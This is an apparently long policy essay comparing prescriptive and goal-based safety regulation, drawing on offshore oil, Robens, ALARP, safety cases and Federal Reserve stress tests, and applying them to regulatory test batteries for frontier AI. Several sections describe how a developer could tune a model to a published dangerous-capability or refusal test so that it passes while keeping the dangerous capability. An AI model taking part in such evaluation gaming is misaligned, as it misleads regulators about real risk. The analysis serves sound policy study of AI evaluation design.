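# Prescriptive and Goal-Based Safety Regulation, and What They Imply for AI Testing

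## Kinds of safety rule, and where an AI test battery fits

Safety regulation requires firms to limit the harm their work and products may do. Prescriptive rules specify exactly what a firm must do, down to the length of a fire hose, while goal-based rules set a goal, such as protecting a crew from fire, and require the firm to show that it has met it. Britain moved its offshore oil industry from prescriptive to goal-based rules after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, and the merits of the change are still disputed.

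Governments that want to regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) face a similar choice. An obvious option is to publish a test battery, which is a set of tests with fixed items or procedures and a pass mark, and require every model to pass it before release. Would this make models safer, or only better at passing the battery? The older industries have a good deal of evidence on this question, but it is easy to apply the wrong part of it because people tend to misclassify test batteries as the wrong kind of safety rule.

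### Two questions to ask of a rule

The usual vocabulary for safety rules is muddled. According to The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), people often contrast rules about how a firm manages its risks with "prescriptive" rules, and sometimes mislabel the former as performance-based. The article summarises the work of a committee of the US National Academies, which set these labels aside and sorted rules by whether they command an action or a result, and whether they target one contributor to the problem or the problem as a whole. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* combines these distinctions into four types of rule and illustrates each with the example of fire on an oil platform.

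A prescriptive rule states the specific action, design or equipment a firm must adopt. Under the Government of Canada's *Canada Oil and Gas Installations Regulations* (1996), every fire hydrant on a manned offshore installation must have a hose no longer than 18 metres, fitted with a 19-millimetre nozzle that can spray or jet. Machinery spaces must have a portable extinguisher within 10 metres of anywhere a worker can stand. An inspector can check these distances and sizes with a tape measure. Britain once regulated its platforms similarly. Hansard (1978), the record of Parliament, reports that the energy secretary, Tony Benn, laid regulations requiring gas detectors, alarms, fixed extinguishing systems and various portable equipment.

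A performance standard sets a measurable result and lets the firm choose how to reach it. The Canadian regulations contain one of these too. If a platform has a deluge system, which floods a space with water from fixed heads, the system must be able to deliver at least 12.2 litres a minute to every square metre of the largest area it serves, with one of its pump systems out of action. The firm can choose the make of pump and the bore of the pipes. But the same section requires two pump systems, so the rule, like many others, combines a performance standard with a prescriptive requirement.

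A management-based duty requires a firm to analyse its own risks, plan for them and document what it does. Britain's 1995 regulations on offshore fire and explosion impose one, which *Prevention of fire and explosion, and emergency response on offshore installations* (2016), from the British workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out with guidance. Regulation 5 places the duty on the platform's operator or owner, called the duty holder. The duty holder must identify the events that could lead to a major fire, evaluate how likely and how serious they are, set standards for the protective measures, choose the measures, and record all of this. The regulation does not specify details such as hose lengths. The duty holder must repeat the exercise as often as is appropriate.

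Regulation 4 is the broadest of the British provisions. It requires the duty holder to take "appropriate measures" to protect people on the installation from fire and explosion, including kinds of fire that no one thought to list. A duty of this kind is the core of goal-based regulation, which sets a broad safety goal and requires the firm to show that it has met that goal.

The National Academies committee classed general duties like regulation 4 as rules about results, but it classed "goal-based" and "safety case" regulation as rules about management, alongside regulation 5. Each classification fits part of the British arrangement, in which regulation 4 sets the goal and the assessment under regulation 5 provides much of the evidence that the firm has met it. If firms had a goal but no duty to show they had met it, the rule would amount to liability after an accident. The committee doubted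 that such liability was enough alone where one failure could be catastrophic. Firms may believe the accident will not happen, or expect bankruptcy to limit what they pay.

The phrase "performance standard" also means different things in North America and Britain. In British offshore practice, the duty holder writes the performance standards for its own platform, and HSE asks only that they be measurable and auditable and relate to the purpose of the equipment. Both regimes use numbers, but the Canadian government set the figure of 12.2 litres itself, whereas a British operator has to work out its own figure and defend it. For AI testing, the important difference is who chooses the measurement and who has to justify the choice.

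None of the four kinds is best in every situation. In the National Academies' summary of the commonly claimed trade-offs, prescriptive rules are easy to verify but target the harm that prompted them least directly. Performance standards target it more directly and allow more freedom, provided someone can measure the result reliably. Management-based duties suit risks whose outcomes are hard to measure, but they require a regulator with the expertise to tell a serious plan from a superficial one.

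### Robens, the 1974 Act and ALARP

Britain came to favour goal-based safety law well before applying it offshore. In 1970 the employment secretary, Barbara Castle, asked a committee under Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the law on safety at work. The committee counted nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 subordinate instruments. Its first complaint in the Robens report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), was that "there is too much law". Much of that law was also obsolete, including 1903 regulations on cutting files by hand and 1921 regulations for a lead-making process that nobody used any more. A new regulation under the Factories Act took five years on average from first draft to promulgation, and one took fifteen.

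The committee's deeper objection was that a mass of detailed rules, enforced by outsiders, taught managers and workers to regard safety as the state's business. It believed this fed apathy, which it considered the main cause of accidents. It proposed that an Act open with general duties, that regulations state objectives "wherever practicable", and that technical methods go in separate codes of practice, which experts could revise as the technology changed.

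Ashton (2022), in *Reflections on Robens*, repeats a figure that was central to the Robens committee's argument: about five in six of the accidents that firms reported under the Factories Act involved no breach of any particular regulation. Allison (1995), in *Nearing The "Sunny Uplands" of Robens' Self Regulation*, written when he ran HSE's offshore division, quotes a similar figure for construction sites in 1966, where 19% of 270 accidents involved a breach. These figures don't show that the rules were irrelevant to the real dangers. Few accidents would involve a breach if the rules were irrelevant, but the same would be true if the rules were excellent and nearly everyone obeyed them, since the accidents they prevented would never reach the statistics. Ashton also cites Chris Sirrs, who studied the committee's background papers and concluded that the committee leaned heavily on its sponsoring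 department and quickly dismissed the trade unions' case for more inspectors and higher fines.

The committee acknowledged that detailed regulations seemed to have worked for power presses, which stamp metal and whose accidents often end in amputation. The regulations arrived in 1965, and reported accidents at the presses they covered fell by about two thirds, from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971. The committee called this strong prima facie evidence for statutory rules "in certain circumstances", while conceding that it could not demonstrate the cause. It said a binding regulation makes more sense when one can describe both the problem and the remedy precisely and neither is likely to change soon. Power presses fit that description well but frontier AI hardly does, which is a reason to be wary of prescriptive rules for AI models, even for someone who thinks Robens was too critical of detailed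 factory rules.

Parliament enacted the central idea two years later. The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and imposes a similar duty to members of the public whom the work may affect. Under section 40, an employer who is prosecuted must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

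The definition of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 coal-mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The Court of Appeal said that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner is excused from acting only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Safety engineers usually write the standard as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", and HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* treats the two phrases as interchangeable outside formal legal drafting.

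This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which recommends a measure when its cost, *C*, is less than the value of the risk reduction, *B*. Under ALARP, the firm must adopt the measure unless *C* exceeds *k* × *B*, where *k* is above 1 and grows with the size of the original risk. HSE's page gives no value for *k*, and HSE warns that no simple formula can decide whether a measure is required. It gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five workers from bruising their knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not.

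A goal-based regime still contains plenty of written detail, but a firm may depart from it if it can justify doing so. HSE inspectors decide most cases by comparing what a firm does with recognised good practice, and a firm that wants to do something else must show that its method controls the risk at least as well. Similarly, a firm that follows the official code of practice on offshore fire has done enough on the matters the code covers. The goal itself matters most where there is no established good practice, and HSE gives new technology as an example. The firm must then work from first principles and weigh for itself the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it.

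Offshore oil was slower to adopt goal-setting rules. By Allison's account, its regulations followed the model of shipping law and were not changed by the Robens reforms. After Piper Alpha, the government required each installation to have a safety case accepted by HSE, and by 1995 new goal-setting regulations were on course to revoke more than 80% of the earlier prescriptive legislation. Allison said inspectors had to move from "almost a tick-list approach" to difficult professional judgement in a fast-changing industry, and admitted that the regulator had found goal-setting as hard to learn as the firms had.

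### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965. An offshore safety case must show that the firm has an effective, independently audited safety management system, has identified every hazard that might cause a major accident, and has reduced the risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

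In any industry, a safety case consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. Here is an example based on HSE's offshore guidance. A platform has a temporary refuge, a protected space where the crew gathers in an emergency. The operator must define how long the refuge will survive and demonstrate that it will last that long. The reasoning might run as follows, with invented numbers.

- **Claim:** the crew can shelter safely in the refuge for 60 minutes during any reasonably foreseeable fire.
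- **Argument:** the operator has identified the foreseeable fires; in each of them the walls, doors and air supply hold out for at least 60 minutes; and gathering and evacuating everyone takes no more than 40.
- **Evidence:** furnace tests of the wall panels, leak tests of the door seals, computer models of how each fire would spread, and timed drills.

Most of the intellectual work in a safety case is in the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. A furnace test shows that a panel withstood a certain heat for a certain time. That result is relevant to the crew's survival only if the argument connects the heat to the fires this platform could have, and the panel to the refuge as built. If the operator forgot that smoke can enter through the ventilation intake, even a perfect furnace result won't repair the claim. A critic can see this omission because the reasoning is written down.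 Feakins and colleagues fault one proposed safety case for AI because it rested a claim of no new cyberattack risk directly on evidence, with no argument in between.

A safety case contains many tests, but the firm chooses them to support its argument and has to explain why they are the right ones. With a test battery, the regulator chooses the same tests in advance for every model.

### A performance standard with a prescribed measurement

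Suppose a government worries that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. It could order developers to remove certain virology papers from the training data, which would be a prescriptive rule. It could order them to study the danger, plan for it and keep records, which would be a management-based duty. Or it could require them to keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable and to prove that they had. A test battery differs from all three because only the model's score counts. It might consist of 200 questions on laboratory work with pathogens, with a rule that no model may be released if it answers at least half of them correctly. The developer could meet that rule by filtering its data, training the model to refuse, adding a separate program that blocks dangerous answers, or using any other method.

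That makes the battery a performance standard. The National Academies' examples of such standards include an electrical component that "passes a test for shock resistance". But the battery is unusually rigid in one respect. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) follows the economist David Hemenway in dividing any performance standard into a requirement, a criterion and a test. The requirement describes in words the quality the rule is meant to achieve, the criterion is the number to reach, and the test is the method of finding out whether the firm has reached it. For the Canadian deluge system, the requirement is enough water on a burning space, the criterion is 12.2 litres a minute per square metre, and a test would measure the flow. For the AI battery, the requirement is that the model should not help anyone build a weapon, the criterion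 is the pass mark, and the test is the list of questions.

The flow of water is almost exactly what the regulator wants. The 200 questions, by contrast, are a small sample of what a malicious user might ask, so the test's value depends on whether the model behaves similarly when asked the rest. The more exactly the rule specifies the sample, the easier it is to meet the criterion without meeting the requirement.

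American rules on engine emissions follow the same pattern. Montgomery and colleagues quote the legal scholar Cary Coglianese on the Environmental Protection Agency's decision to let manufacturers choose how to cut nitrogen oxides. To make that freedom workable, the agency kept adding testing requirements until the procedure reached "an extraordinary level of prescriptiveness". Manufacturers employed teams of engineers just to understand and comply with it, and the agency spent decades refining its protocols. The rules were no less prescriptive overall, because they now specified in detail how to measure emissions instead of how to cut them.

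The battery doesn't fit the usual division between prescriptive and goal-based regulation, because it fixes the questions a model must pass but lets developers choose how to make the model safe. Calling it prescriptive wrongly suggests the problem Robens described, in which the law holds firms to outdated methods. Developers can adopt a better method at once, although the questions themselves go out of date. Calling the battery goal-based is a more serious mistake, because it obscures a difference in responsibility. A platform operator under regulation 4 remains answerable for a fire that no checklist mentions, but if the battery is the whole of the law, a developer whose model passes has met its obligation even if the model is dangerous in a way that none of the 200 questions covers.

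Whether a test is fixed is also separate from whether it is published. A regulator can use the same questions every year but keep them secret from those being tested, which makes it a held-out test. It can also publish the subject matter and the pass mark but write new questions each time. Much of the argument about AI test batteries concerns tests that are both fixed and published, because developers can prepare for the exact questions.

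### What it means to pass

AI safety batteries mix tests on which a low score is good with tests on which a high score is good, as it is on most AI tests. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as troubleshooting the growth of a pathogen, and the model passes by scoring low. A safeguard test records whether a system refuses or blocks harmful requests, and the system passes by stopping nearly all of them.

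This matters for contamination, a standard worry about AI testing, in which test items or close copies of them appear in a model's training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, so a published test can end up there by accident. Contamination raises a model's score, which makes the model look better on an ordinary test of skill but worse on a dangerous-capability evaluation. Suppose a model can really answer 40% of questions like the 200 in the earlier example. It should get 80 right and pass. If 60 of the questions leaked into its training data and it has memorised the answers, it gets those 60 plus 40% of the other 140, which makes 116, or 58%, and it fails although it is no more dangerous than before.

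An error in that direction is on the side of caution, because it does not by itself let a dangerous model through. But it may hold back a harmless model, and a developer can blame leaked questions for a high score that was in fact genuine.

A developer can get an unsafe model to pass by tuning to the test, which means changing a product so that it does better on the test without a matching improvement in what the test is meant to measure. Suppose a second model can correctly answer 60% of such questions, so it should fail with 120 correct out of 200. Its developer knows 60 of the questions and trains the model to refuse them or get them wrong. The model now scores zero on those and 60% on the other 140, for a total of 84, or 42%, which is low enough to pass. It can still help with a pathogen almost as well as before, and a user who asks about the same procedures in other words will get that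 help.

Tuning to the test works just as well on a safeguard test. A developer can train a model to refuse every prompt on a published list, and its refusal rate on that list will approach 100% while its refusal rate on new requests stays the same. The effect of contamination is less predictable. The score is likely to rise if the training data pair the harmful prompts with refusals, but may fall if the prompts appear with full answers.

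Accidental exposure tends to overstate a dangerous capability, while deliberate preparation understates it, so the two should be treated as separate problems, although both are often called "leaked" tests. The published score also can't distinguish preparation from real progress. If a developer removes the dangerous knowledge from a model, its score on the 200 questions will also fall, perhaps to the same 42%. The two models' scores differ only on questions the developer has never seen, where the model that has lost the knowledge still scores low and the tuned one returns to about 60%.

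## What economic theory says about fixed and published tests

Economists have studied how people respond to known and hidden tests, with examples from speed limits, school exams and bank regulation. They find that whether publishing a test works better than keeping it secret depends on the conditions, so the choice for AI tests depends on which of those conditions hold.

### When a precise rule is worth writing

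Before deciding whether to publish a test, a regulator must decide whether to fix one in advance. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated this choice as a question of timing. Under a rule, lawmakers decide what conduct is lawful before anyone acts, for example by forbidding drivers to exceed 55 miles an hour. An AI test battery is a rule in this sense. Under a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court decides afterwards. A standard in this legal sense is a general duty, like the British duty to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, and has little in common with a performance standard.

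Rules cost more to write, because somebody has to work out the right speed limit, but they are cheaper to use. A driver can read the limit off a sign, and a court only has to establish how fast the car was going. So a rule makes more sense the more often people apply it. If a rule costs an extra *F* to write and saves *s* each of the *N* times someone applies it, it is cheaper overall when *N* × *s* is greater than *F*.

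Suppose a battery of test questions costs £20 million more to write than a general duty, and judging a model against it costs £1.5 million less than judging the model from scratch. The battery pays for itself at the fourteenth model. If the questions go out of date within a year, the regulator must test at least fourteen models every year to justify the expense. There are few frontier models, but developers also release many updates that a regulator might want to test.

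Part of the saving goes to the firm, which can look up a rule but may need expert advice to predict how a court will apply a standard. That saving matters a good deal to a small business but much less to a developer that spends billions of dollars on its models.

Precise rules also cause errors. They can be over-inclusive and catch harmless conduct, as when a safe model fails a battery because it has memorised leaked answers. They can also be under-inclusive and miss harmful conduct, as when a model passes all 200 questions and then helps with a pathogen that none of them covered. If these errors cost *e* more per model than the errors of case-by-case judgement, the battery is worth writing only when *N* × (*s* − *e*) is greater than *F*. If *e* exceeds *s*, the battery is not worth writing however many models are tested, and a single missed catastrophe could make *e* very large.

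Kaplow argued that these errors arise because a law is simple, not because it is written in advance. Lawmakers can write a complicated rule in advance, just as a court can apply a vague standard crudely. A test with 10,000 varied questions would miss less than one with 200. Simple commands also lead people to devise schemes to get around them, a disadvantage Kaplow (1997) discusses in *General Characteristics of Rules*.

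This analysis assumes that regulators can find out beforehand what the law ought to require, if they spend enough. For AI, some of that knowledge may not exist until the model has been built. Waiting for a court to apply a general duty after a catastrophe is no better, because the harm is already done. A regulator can avoid both problems by judging each model on its own facts before release, much as HSE judges a safety case. It must then bear the expense of a full assessment each time, which is more affordable when there are few models.

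### Measured and unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and staff who respond strongly to bonuses. They argued that most jobs involve several tasks, and employers can measure only some of them. A school that pays teachers based on their pupils' test scores will get more test preparation and less teaching that encourages curiosity.

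In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the effort has a personal cost. The employer sees an imperfect measure of the results and pays a bonus in proportion to it. Take the case of two tasks, where the employer can measure only the first. Let *B*₁ be the value to the employer of one more unit of the measured task, *B*₂ the value of one more unit of the unmeasured task, and *d* the amount of unmeasured work that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. If the measure is perfectly accurate, the best bonus per unit is

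*B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂.

The employer should set the bonus for measured work at the value that work adds, minus the value of what it displaces. If the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the best bonus is smaller still, because it makes the worker's pay depend partly on luck.

Now let the employer be a regulator and the worker an AI developer. Suppose a unit of work on tested dangers is worth 10 in reduced harm, and a unit of work on untested dangers is worth 12. If the two kinds of work don't compete, the regulator should reward each unit of work on tested dangers with the full 10. If each of those units takes three quarters of a unit away from work on untested dangers, the right reward is 10 − 0.75 × 12 = 1. If the two compete one for one, the right reward is 10 − 12 = −2, so the regulator would do better to discourage work on the tested dangers.

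Competition of this kind is plausible, because the same small group of safety researchers may work on both tested and untested dangers. But a strict test can displace untested safety work only if the developer would do some of it without a reward, whether from conviction or for fear of lawsuits or a bad reputation. The value of *d* can also be negative. For example, if a developer builds a better general method for refusing harmful requests in order to pass the test, that method may also make the untested dangers easier to deal with. In that case the regulator should reward test results more strongly than their direct value alone would justify.

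In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer still gets the measured task done, but a developer who tunes to the test can raise its score without doing even that task. One can add tuning to their model as a third activity with no value to the regulator. Any reward for the score then also rewards tuning, and the easier tuning is, the more of it the developer will do.

People often use Goodhart's law to describe both problems. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once authorities rely on them for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is too sweeping. Whether this happens depends on how much useful work the target displaces and how easily someone can hit the target without doing the work.

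### Whether to announce the questions

A regulator that has settled on a test can still keep its contents secret. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares the choice between publishing a test and keeping it secret to deciding whether to announce where police patrol a highway. When police are few and fines are low, drivers who don't know where the patrols are will speed everywhere, because the expected fine is too small to deter them. Announcing the locations slows traffic there. When police are plentiful or fines are high, hidden patrols make drivers obey the limit everywhere.

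Lazear applied the same reasoning to exams. Pupils who find learning difficult will not study the whole subject when any given part has only a small chance of coming up, so they learn more if the teacher announces exactly what the test will cover. Pupils who learn easily learn more if the teacher leaves the contents vague.

In an AI version of this problem, there are 100 routes by which someone could get dangerous help from a model. Closing each route costs the developer 1. The regulator has the budget to test 10 routes, and the developer pays a penalty of *P* for each tested route it left open.

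If the regulator announces the 10 routes, closing each one costs the developer 1, and leaving it open brings a certain penalty of *P*. The developer closes those 10 if *P* is above 1, and never closes the other 90. If the regulator instead picks 10 at random and keeps them secret, each route has a one in ten chance of being tested, so the average penalty for leaving it open is 0.1 × *P*. This exceeds the cost of closing it when *P* is above 10, in which case the developer closes all 100. Otherwise it closes none.

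| Penalty per failed item | Routes closed if the 10 are public | Routes closed if the 10 are random and hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1 and 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 10 | 10 | 100 |

Publication works better in the middle row and secrecy in the last. At a penalty of 5, for instance, a developer facing hidden tests would rather pay an average of 50 in penalties than spend 100 on closing everything.

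Most proposals for AI testing would block a release instead of charging for each failure, but the pattern is similar. Suppose the developer must pass all 10 items to make a release worth *V*. If the items are hidden, closing 90 routes gives it only a 33% chance of passing, and closing 99 gives it 90%. Closing the last few routes raises that chance the most, so the developer will close all of them if *V* is above 100 and none otherwise. If the items are public, it closes only the 10 tested routes, and does so when *V* is above 10. A release that earns billions of dollars may well be above the higher threshold, which favours keeping the items hidden. However, the example assumes that developers can reliably close every route, and they have no method that does this at any price.

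Regulators also have options between full publication and full secrecy. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) showed that police trying to minimise crime may do best with unpredictable bursts of heavy surveillance. A regulator can concentrate its testing in a similar way. Suppose the penalty is 6, which is too low for hidden tests drawn from all 100 routes to have any effect. The regulator announces that it will draw its 10 items from a named group of 50. Each route in the group then has a one in five chance of being tested, and the average penalty for leaving it open is 1.2, so the developer closes all 50. If it knew the exact items, it would close only those 10. In practice, the regulator would publish the subject matter and write new questions each time.

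All of this assumes that the developer closes routes one at a time. Suppose it could instead buy a general fix that closes all 100 for 30. If the test is public, the developer will still patch the 10 announced routes for 10. If the test is hidden, it expects to pay 10 × *P* in penalties for leaving every route open, so it buys the general fix once *P* is above 3. Secrecy is therefore better over a wider range of *P*. But if the general fix costs only 5, it is also the cheapest way to pass a public test, so publication does no harm. The case for secrecy thus depends partly on whether broad AI safety methods are cheaper than narrow patches.

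Tuning weakens the case for publishing a test. Drivers who know where a patrol is do slow down on that stretch of road. But a developer that knows the questions might spend 0.01 on tuning its model to them and leave all 100 routes open, much as some carmakers programmed diesel engines to run cleanly only during emissions tests. Publication then loses its advantage even in the middle row of the table.

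### Misusers who can change routes

The table counts closed routes, which is a good measure of safety only if closing each route prevents a separate share of the harm. In Lazear's example, slower traffic on one road is worth having even if drivers speed on all the others. Similarly, a pupil who learns a tenth of a subject is better off than one who learns none. But someone trying to misuse an AI model can try another route when one is closed.

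Suppose the developer has closed 10 of the 100 routes, and a misuser tries different routes at random. The first attempt has a 90% chance of success, and the chance of succeeding within two attempts is over 99%. If the regulator has published the list, the misuser can skip the closed routes and succeed at once. Even if the developer closes 90 routes, a misuser without the list has a 67% chance of finding an open one within 10 attempts.

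In the middle row, this removes most of the benefit of publishing the test. The developer closes 10 routes if the test is public and none if it is hidden, but a determined misuser gets through either way. Only a hidden test with a penalty above 10 stops such a person, because the developer then closes every route. If the regulator can't raise the penalty that far, it should test more routes before worrying much about whether to publish them. With 50 hidden tests instead of 10, the developer closes every route once the penalty is above 2.

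The conclusion is weaker when routes differ in difficulty. If the regulator picks the 10 easiest, closing them forces misusers onto harder ones, which many may lack the skill or patience to use. The conclusion is also weaker for accidents. A user who asks for medical advice and gets a dangerous answer isn't looking for a gap in the model's defences, so correcting any such error prevents some harm. Published tests are therefore more useful against common errors than against deliberate misuse.

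### Why secrecy can be harmful

Secret tests can also discourage firms from doing useful things. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) analyses this problem in banking. In a stress test, a regulator imagines a severe recession and uses mathematical models to estimate how much each bank would lose. Each bank needs enough capital (its shareholders' money) to absorb its losses. If the regulator reveals its models, banks can game them by buying assets whose risks the models underestimate. If it keeps them secret, banks may avoid investments that would benefit society because they fear failing the test.

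In an invented example, a bank is considering loans to small businesses that would earn it 3 and also benefit the wider economy. The bank thinks there is a one in four chance that the regulator's secret model treats such loans harshly enough to make it fail the test, which would cost it 20. The expected cost is 5, more than the loans would earn, so the bank doesn't lend. If the regulator revealed that the model treats the loans fairly, the bank would make them.

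The regulator can instead keep the model secret but make the test easier. If the chance of failure falls to one in ten, the expected cost falls to 2 and the bank lends. Leitner and Williams found that an easier test can solve the underinvestment problem, but that some disclosure may still be best, for example when banks have a high appetite for risk or when shortages of capital are not very costly. Among the simpler disclosure policies they considered, the best is a cutoff, where the regulator reveals its model if it falls on one side of a threshold and keeps it secret otherwise.

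A secret AI test, such as the American government's classified benchmark, could have a similar drawback. A developer that doesn't know which biology questions will count against it may train its model to refuse nearly all of them, including those from vaccine researchers. The regulator could reduce this caution by publishing examples of what it considers harmful and harmless. But one condition that favours disclosure is that failures do limited harm, and a model that could help someone start a pandemic doesn't meet it. A regulator worried about such a model has more reason to accept that the model will be somewhat less useful.

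Leitner and Williams also assume that the regulator already has a working model of the risk and needs only to decide how much to reveal. With AI, the regulator's model may be poor. Publishing the test questions would then let outside researchers check them and point out mistakes, a benefit that Leitner and Williams's analysis leaves out.

### The Federal Reserve's decision to publish

The United States has debated this choice for the past two years. Its central bank, the Federal Reserve, first tested the largest banks in 2009, during the financial crisis. It now uses an annual test to help set how much capital each bank must hold, so a worse result is expensive. According to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), the Federal Reserve described its models only broadly until 2018. From 2019 it released more about certain equations and key variables and showed how the models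 treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still withheld the full models.

In December 2024, bank trade associations sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that it should release its models and recession scenarios for public comment. The Federal Reserve (2025) then proposed to publish the models, invite comment on them and amend its framework for designing scenarios.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve and formerly its vice chair for supervision, opposed the plan. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Barr (2025) compared full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". He said that some banks gamed the test in the late 2010s by buying short-term hedges that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected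 losses by billions of dollars. They offered little real protection because they would have been prohibitively expensive to renew once a recession began.

This is good evidence that banks will tune their balance sheets to a test. But they did it before the Federal Reserve published its full models, so secrecy didn't prevent it. The banks needed only a fair idea of the scenario. Supervisors eventually dealt with the hedges by using their own judgement, which suggests that a regulator needs people who can recognise gaming whether or not it publishes the test.

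In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) added objections that apply beyond banking. He argued that banks would complain about the parts of a model that were too harsh and keep quiet about those that were too lenient, so each round of comments would weaken the test. Banks might also rely on the regulator's models and neglect their own risk analysis, which is the displacement that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. That could produce a "model monoculture" in which everyone misses the same dangers. Barr also pointed out that the proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not estimate its effect on capital, and that the Federal Reserve couldn't take back the details once it released them.

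Hintze (2026) reported that Michelle Bowman, the current vice chair for supervision, expected disclosure to improve market discipline, fairness and the effectiveness of the tests, and that the banks blamed opaque models for volatile capital requirements. Six trade associations argued in a release on InsuranceNewsNet, *FED PROPOSAL MARKS PROGRESS IN IMPROVING STRESS TEST TRANSPARENCY*, that a transparent test would encourage banks to enter businesses that flaws in earlier tests may have discouraged. This is close to Leitner and Williams's concern about underinvestment. The associations represent firms that would gain from lower capital requirements, but the point about fairness doesn't depend on their motives, because a bank can't easily challenge a costly mistake in a model it has never seen.

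The Federal Reserve (2026) announced in February that it would leave banks' stress-related capital requirements unchanged until 2027, when it could use models that reflected public comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, called this the stagnation he had predicted, because the requirements would no longer reflect the banks' latest risks. A single delay during a change of system is weak evidence that the tests will stagnate permanently, though it shows that public comment takes time.

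On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve's board approved the changes by six votes to one, with Barr voting against. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Federal Reserve will ask for comments on its models and scenarios every year and average each bank's results over two years. 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reported that the averaging will begin in 2028, and that the Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially altering their overall level. The Federal Reserve will also test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks each year and count the worse result, which makes it harder for them to pass by preparing for just one. Nobody yet knows how much banks will game the new system.

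Barr's preferred alternative was to stop using stress tests to set capital requirements. The Federal Reserve would raise the ordinary requirements to compensate, and could then keep its models private and change them freely, because the legal reason for publishing them would be gone. An AI regulator could also use hidden tests to look for weaknesses, and a separate duty could require developers to fix them. But in the 100-route example, a developer closes every route only if failing the hidden test has serious consequences. The regulator would therefore have to act firmly on what it found, and developers would then have the same reason as the banks to demand to see the test.

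## What disaster inquiries found: Piper Alpha, Nimrod and Grenfell Tower

A public inquiry can obtain a company's records and question its staff, so it can find out how firms and inspectors behaved in at least one disaster, which economic models have to assume. Piper Alpha was an oil platform under mostly detailed rules. The Nimrod was a military aircraft with a safety case. Grenfell Tower was a block of flats whose builders had to meet a broad legal requirement, which the building industry usually met by following official guidance and citing fire tests. The three inquiries show how different kinds of safety regulation can fail, and the Grenfell inquiry also shows in unusual detail what manufacturers did with tests whose procedure they knew.

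### The rules in force on Piper Alpha

Britain's first offshore regime had hardly any safety rules. When Parliament opened the continental shelf to drilling in 1964, the government saved time by copying licence terms from onshore regulations of 1935, and the minister told licensees to follow an industry code of practice. Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, notes that the minister could punish a breach of the code only by revoking the licence, which might be grossly out of proportion to the offence. In December 1965 the drilling rig Sea Gem sank and thirteen men died. The inquiry asked for a statutory code with credible penalties, but warned that generalisations about such a large and complex industry could be "both inapt and dangerous".

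Parliament passed the necessary Act in 1971 and left the details to regulations, which legislators thought ministers could change quickly as the technology developed. Officials took until 1980 to produce all eleven. The regulations on controlling wells came last, four years after Piper Alpha began production.

The regime was less prescriptive than people often suggest. The general duty in the 1974 Act, to keep employees safe so far as is reasonably practicable, had applied offshore since 1977. The Department of Energy enforced both that duty and the detailed regulations, and also licensed companies to look for and produce oil. Paterson calls the combination untidy at best and incoherent at worst. A government committee under J. H. Burgoyne reviewed it in 1980 and left it in place, though two dissenting members warned that the regulator and the industry might have come to share values.

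The 1988 Piper Alpha disaster can't be blamed entirely on prescriptive rules. A goal-based duty was also in force, and the department that enforced both had a possible conflict of interest, though the conflict may not have mattered much. According to Hansard (1990), the energy secretary, John Wakeham, told the Commons that the inquiry had found no evidence that the department put production before safety.

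### The explosion, and the inspection a few weeks earlier

On 6 July 1988, one of Piper Alpha's two pumps for condensate, a light liquid that separates out of natural gas, stopped working. The night shift tried to start the other pump, which was out of service for maintenance. According to Vielvoye's (1990) summary of the inquiry's conclusions, the men did not know that someone had removed a safety valve from the second pump's relief line and fitted a blank flange, which was not leak-tight. They should have learned this from the shift handover or from the permit-to-work system, which requires a written permit for each job so that it doesn't conflict with other work. Both failed, and condensate escaped and exploded.

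The explosion cut the main power and disabled the control room. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years*, the wall protecting the control room could resist fire but not a blast, because the designers had expected the platform to process oil, not gas. The firefighting water supply also failed. The operator, Occidental, kept the diesel fire pumps on manual control whenever divers were working, a practice unique to Piper Alpha that continued despite advice to change it. Even if the pumps had started, scale would have blocked many of the spray heads.

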